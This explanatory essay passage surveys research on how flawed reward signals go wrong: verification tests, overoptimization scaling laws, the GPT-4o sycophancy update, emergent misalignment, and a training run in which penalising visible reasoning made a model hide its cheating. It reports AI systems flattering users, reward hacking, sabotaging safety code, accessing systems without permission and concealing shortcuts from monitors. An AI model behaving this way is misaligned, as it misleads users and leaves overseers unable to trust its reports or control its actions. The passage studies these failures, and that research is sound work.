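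This doesn't show that ordinary reward models would fail in the same way, since they give graded scores. A score that falls with every extra milligram would solve the dosing problem completely. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a graded score and then optimizing it can always succeed when success is possible.

Hanneke and colleagues also work out exactly when success is possible. Suppose the learner knows that the true reward belongs to some class of reward functions, and consider a list of d cases, each made up of a prompt and two answers. Suppose also that, for every way of picking one winner per case, some reward function in the class approves all the winners and rejects all the losers. Then knowing the winners in some cases doesn't help the learner predict the rest. The "alignment dimension" of the class is the largest d for which such a list exists. Hanneke and colleagues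 prove that a learner can reach any desired reliability with a finite amount of data if and only if the alignment dimension is finite. In the dosing problem it is zero, because no reward function in the class approves a higher dose and rejects a lower one.

Their method learns to compare answers by training on pairs with one good and one bad answer. Given a new prompt, it compares every candidate answer with every other and picks the one with the most wins. If it judges every good-bad pair correctly, each good answer beats every bad one, while a bad answer can beat only other bad ones, so the winner must be good. The comparisons must be very accurate. With γ = 0.1 and a 1% limit on failures, the proof uses 53 candidates, which form 1,378 pairs, and the learner may misjudge only about one random pair in 276,000. The training data the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the alignment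 dimension.

The guarantee covers new prompts only if they come from the same distribution as the training prompts. It limits the average rate of failure, but not how bad a failure can be. The learner also can't do better than the best answer in the batch. If one in a billion of a model's research plans would lead to a cure, the formula gives a batch size of 4.6 billion plans for a 99% chance of including one.

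### Short tests for finished systems

Checking an agent's values may be much easier than teaching them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a test of a few questions, similar to a driving test, that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones. They call a robot ε-value aligned if its regret under the human's reward is at most ε from every starting state.

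Their exact tests assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward, and that its reward and the human's are both weighted sums of the same known features. In each state, the tester compares an action that is best under the human's reward with a worse one, and calculates how much more of each feature the best action leads to. The sum of these differences, weighted by the human's weights, is always positive. If the sum is also positive under the robot's weights for every such pair of actions, then any policy that is optimal for the robot is optimal for the human. The tester can leave out redundant pairs, which often makes the test short. It can find the robot's weights by asking for them directly, or by asking for the rewards of at most as many states as there are features. It can also ask the robot which of two courses of action it prefers.

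In one small grid world, a robot on an island has to reach a goal worth 50, where each step on land costs 1 and each step in water costs 50. Two questions are enough to check its values, one to confirm that it prefers going to the goal over wandering on land, and one to confirm that it prefers land to water. Watching the robot can't give the same certainty, because a robot that acts partly at random might do something different the next time it reaches the same state.

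People can't usually write down their own reward weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences between trajectories in a driving simulator. With a simulated human, one test of six questions, selected from 100 preferences, classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. The simulated human had a reward of the assumed form, so the difference may be partly because that form fits real people less well, though one pilot study is weak evidence.

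Another theorem shows that two environments are enough to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, including ones the tester has never tried, if the tester can design the two and see the robot's whole policy in each. To see why two might be enough, suppose the human values a certain state at 0.6, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The tester can offer the robot a choice between that state and a gamble between the best and worst states. A robot with the same values should turn down a 59% chance of the best state and accept a 61% chance. The tester can do this for every state, putting the less attractive gambles in one environment and the more attractive ones in the other. If the robot always chooses correctly, its reward is within 0.01 of the human's in every state on this scale, so the basic bound on uniform error limits its regret.

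This would remove the worry about states missing from the training data, but only because the test covers every state. The two queries contain two choices for each state, so nobody could carry them out with 2¹⁰⁰ states. Amin and colleagues' binary search has the same problem, and it also needs more rounds because it must find an unknown reward instead of confirming a known one.

All of these tests also work only if the robot has the same reward during the test as afterwards and answers according to it. They would not detect the kind of system Grace describes, which only pretends to have the intended values.

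## What happens when learned rewards are optimized in practice?

The theorems cover what could happen when a system optimizes a flawed reward. Researchers test what usually happens by training systems on a proxy and tracking a separate measure of quality. Their results mostly favour the view that tolerable error depends on optimization pressure, since optimizing the same proxy often improves quality early in training and lowers it later. The point at which quality starts to fall varies with the model, the reward and the data, and some experiments never reached it.

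### Rise and fall

The traffic simulation in which cars blocked a highway's on-ramps comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a 2022 paper by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt. They trained agents on deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of their neural networks or the length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

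Sometimes the change was sudden. Small networks trained to raise average speed learned to merge into traffic. Networks above a certain size learned to stop cars on the ramp instead, which earned more reward but made commutes much longer. Average speed was a flawed proxy for both, but the smaller networks had not found a way to exploit it, so tests on weaker agents would have given no warning of the change.

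Learned rewards are harder to study because nobody can compute the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

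They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gains in gold score roughly followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

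where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the best of 19 answers gave the highest gold score, for example, the whole gain would be gone at the best of about 8,100. The second curve is more forgiving, with the gain lasting until the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

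Larger reward models reached higher peak gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early. Unlike Pan's agents, a larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one.

Later work found a similar decline in direct preference optimization, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes another common remedy, which is to train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

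### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. Suppose that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all possible answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

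$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from K comes from an inequality relating averages under two distributions. For every positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K). The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. A policy can at best pick the top answer among those that suit the prompt, and the average maximum of n draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean.

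More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of just over a third for 500 times as much data. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimization, K, should grow with the logarithm of M, so the extra data in this example would justify about 6.2 more units of KL divergence.

In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 prompts, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, the researchers tried values of n up to 8,192 and found the one at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy and labels without noise, a curve proportional to √(ln M), plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so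 the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Grace expects learned values to improve with data, and in these experiments they did, with sharply diminishing returns. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already produced. Reinforcement learning can lead to behaviour that such a sample rarely contains. Their theorem also puts an upper limit on the gain, but it doesn't show that true reward must fall once optimization exceeds what the data support.

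### Accurate judges that train worse models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds of reward model and found that training with the more accurate kind usually produced a model that wrote less well.

The task was to write short stories. The researchers trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its verdicts on other pairs to train smaller judges. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before choosing a story, while "answer-only" judges just choose. At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often.

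The researchers next used these judges to train story-writing models. At each step, the model wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the model became more likely to write stories like it. The table shows the gold judge's measure of the lead that the best version trained by an answer-only judge had over the best version trained by a thinking judge. Elo is a rating scale from chess, and the last column converts the lead into an expected share of wins.

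| Writer (billions of parameters) | Judge (billions) | Answer-only lead, Elo | 95% interval | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

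The pattern also appeared within one kind of judge. A thinking judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained a better writer.

Raychev and colleagues measured accuracy on stories by people, but the judges assessed stories by a model that was changing in response to their verdicts, so the problem may partly be one of data coverage. Writers trained by thinking judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, and those trained by answer-only judges lost 60. In one comparison, a writer trained by a thinking judge peaked at 803 and ended at 501, below the 542 of a writer whose thinking judge had received no special training.

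The writer's size also mattered. With a thinking judge of 4 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter writer at around step 320, while the two smallest writers were still near their best at the end of about 460 steps. This pattern resembles what Pan and colleagues found. With an answer-only judge, however, larger writers did better.

Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped in these experiments. Across a 50-fold range, the weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating, about 1,120, compared with about 380 for the strongest. A developer who stopped early out of caution would have missed most of the improvement. The result covers only one answer-only judge and doesn't show what would happen with an even weaker penalty.

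The comparison between judges has two weaknesses. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so written reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The gold judge is also an answer-only model, so it may favour writers trained by answer-only judges. When a different and much larger model compared the best outputs in two of the settings, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, about half. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side began with the same line. Readers would probably find that tiresome, yet the gold judge rated the stories highly. No experiment with a gold model can detect a loss of quality that the gold model overlooks.

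### Why some errors help

Shang and colleagues explain part of the gap between accuracy and usefulness by looking at how training moves probability between answers. In their simplest model, each answer y has a logit, a number that the model converts into a probability. During training the logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its proxy reward and V the average proxy reward at that moment. An answer gains ground if it scores above average, but it gains slowly if the model rarely gives it.

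Suppose an excellent answer earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and each of the many bad ones −1. At first the model gives the excellent answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so the average reward is about −0.82. The excellent answer is further above average, but the mediocre one is 100 times as common, so the mediocre answer's logit rises 89 times as fast. Soon the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and the average approaches 0.8. The mediocre answer then has almost no advantage left, and the excellent one is so rare that its logit hardly moves.

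Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, which makes it less accurate by any ordinary measure. The excellent answer is then the only one that scores above average, so its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the error can save an arbitrarily long time if the excellent answer is rare enough at first.

The same reasoning applies to other errors. Giving a bad answer the highest score is harmful because training will push the model toward it. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also be harmful, since training may stall there. Unless the answer is actually the best one, a wrong score below the current average is usually benign, because training makes the answer less likely anyway.

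Their theorem that errors on rare answers are benign in a short run applies only if the combined starting probability of those answers is below a limit proportional to e^(−10B²T). Here T is the length of training and B is the largest size of the numerical descriptions the model uses for answers. If B is 1, each extra unit of training time lowers the limit by a factor of about 22,000. Because the condition is only sufficient, longer training might do no harm in practice, but an error that is safe to ignore in a short run may not be safe in a long one.

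To test the theory, the researchers trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using each of 13 reward models in turn. They took the true scores from a separate reward model. They then ranked the reward models by accuracy and by how much the language model improved. The correlation between the two rankings stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

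A revised measure ignores a misranking if the worse answer still scores below the current average. It usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations remained weak. Giving less weight to errors on improbable answers did not consistently help, although the theory treats those errors as harmless.

Shang and colleagues also trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both led it to learn both. In some other cases, half credit worked and all-or-nothing credit failed. So a reward closer to the true one may train a better or a worse model, depending on what the model can already do.

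### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

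The change to the reward may look small, since it added one signal to an existing mixture. The new model also looked good on average. It did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release checked for flattery.

The uniform error was probably not small. The basic bound implies that if a system picks an answer whose true reward is L below that of the best one, the proxy must be wrong by at least L/2 on one of the two. Suppose that praising a user's plan to stop taking necessary medication is 0.8 worse than questioning it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a system gives the praise because it scores higher, its proxy must be wrong by at least 0.4 on one of those responses. OpenAI has not published the scores, so nobody outside the company can check this.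 But the proxy looks like one with a low average error and large errors on certain prompts, and the case is not evidence that a tiny error in every situation can be ruinous.

OpenAI could restore the old model within about a day, although it could not undo any advice that people had already followed. It corrected the fault quickly largely because flattery is visible in ordinary conversation and hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. If a more capable system's errors affected only rare, consequential actions, people might take longer to notice them, and the GPT-4o case offers no evidence about how long.

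### Narrow training with wide effects

In February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported a stranger failure. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The model then also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave almost none.

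When the researchers kept the assistant's answers the same but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code without being asked.

Others soon reproduced the effect. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and their misaligned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A team at OpenAI found it both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

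The error was small only in that it involved few examples and a narrow subject. All 6,000 examples showed bad behaviour, so the average error on the training data was as large as it could be. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the bounds on small errors, but it does undermine the hope that an error confined to one subject in training will affect only that subject. The theorems describe what follows from optimizing a given proxy, whereas the problem here is how a model generalizes to situations that its training data leave out.

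In these cases the damage was easy to reverse. The OpenAI team restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples. But in a 2025 Anthropic paper, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported damage that was harder to reverse. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in environments where those tricks worked, which Anthropic had used for a real product. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

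After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, this model behaved well in chat but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misalignment, even though the model went on cheating. As with the security class, the same behaviour earned the same reward, and the outcome depended on the context. Measuring the error in the rewards would not distinguish the two runs. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect outside a company's production training. They have published their code and some of the models.

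Most of this evidence comes from test questions and staged tasks. It can't show whether a more capable model would pursue harmful aims over months, or whether a few hundred good examples would be enough to correct it. Recent models can at least do harm that retraining would not reverse. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission. The models were taking part in security tests without their usual safeguards, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Rewarding only task success could produce this willingness, but the incidents alone don't establish that it did.

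### Penalizing what a model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

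During training, features of the model's solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had largely stopped cheating. The share of cheating that the model did without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applies to cheating itself, every 100 instances of cheating at the start became 126 by the end. Silent cheating would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 instances to about 46, while cheating that the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80.

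At the start, reasoning that didn't mention cheating was a fairly good proxy for honest work, because the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts. The average error on its early behaviour may therefore have been small, though we can't calculate it without knowing the size of the penalty. But shortcuts the model didn't mention received no penalty. Training made these more common, much as it made cars stop on the ramps in the traffic simulation, and so the proxy became a poor one.

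In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in cheating, which can also grow during training for other reasons. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a method called trait selection decomposition, which may help separate such causes by measuring how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common.

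Google could discard the model, so the damage was fully reversible. A developer who made the same mistake in a production run and noticed only the 61% drop might instead release the model and trust its reasoning more than before. The researchers could detect silent cheating because the solutions still contained recognizable signs of it. The figures don't indicate how often a more capable model would cheat, or whether its solutions would contain signs that people could recognize.
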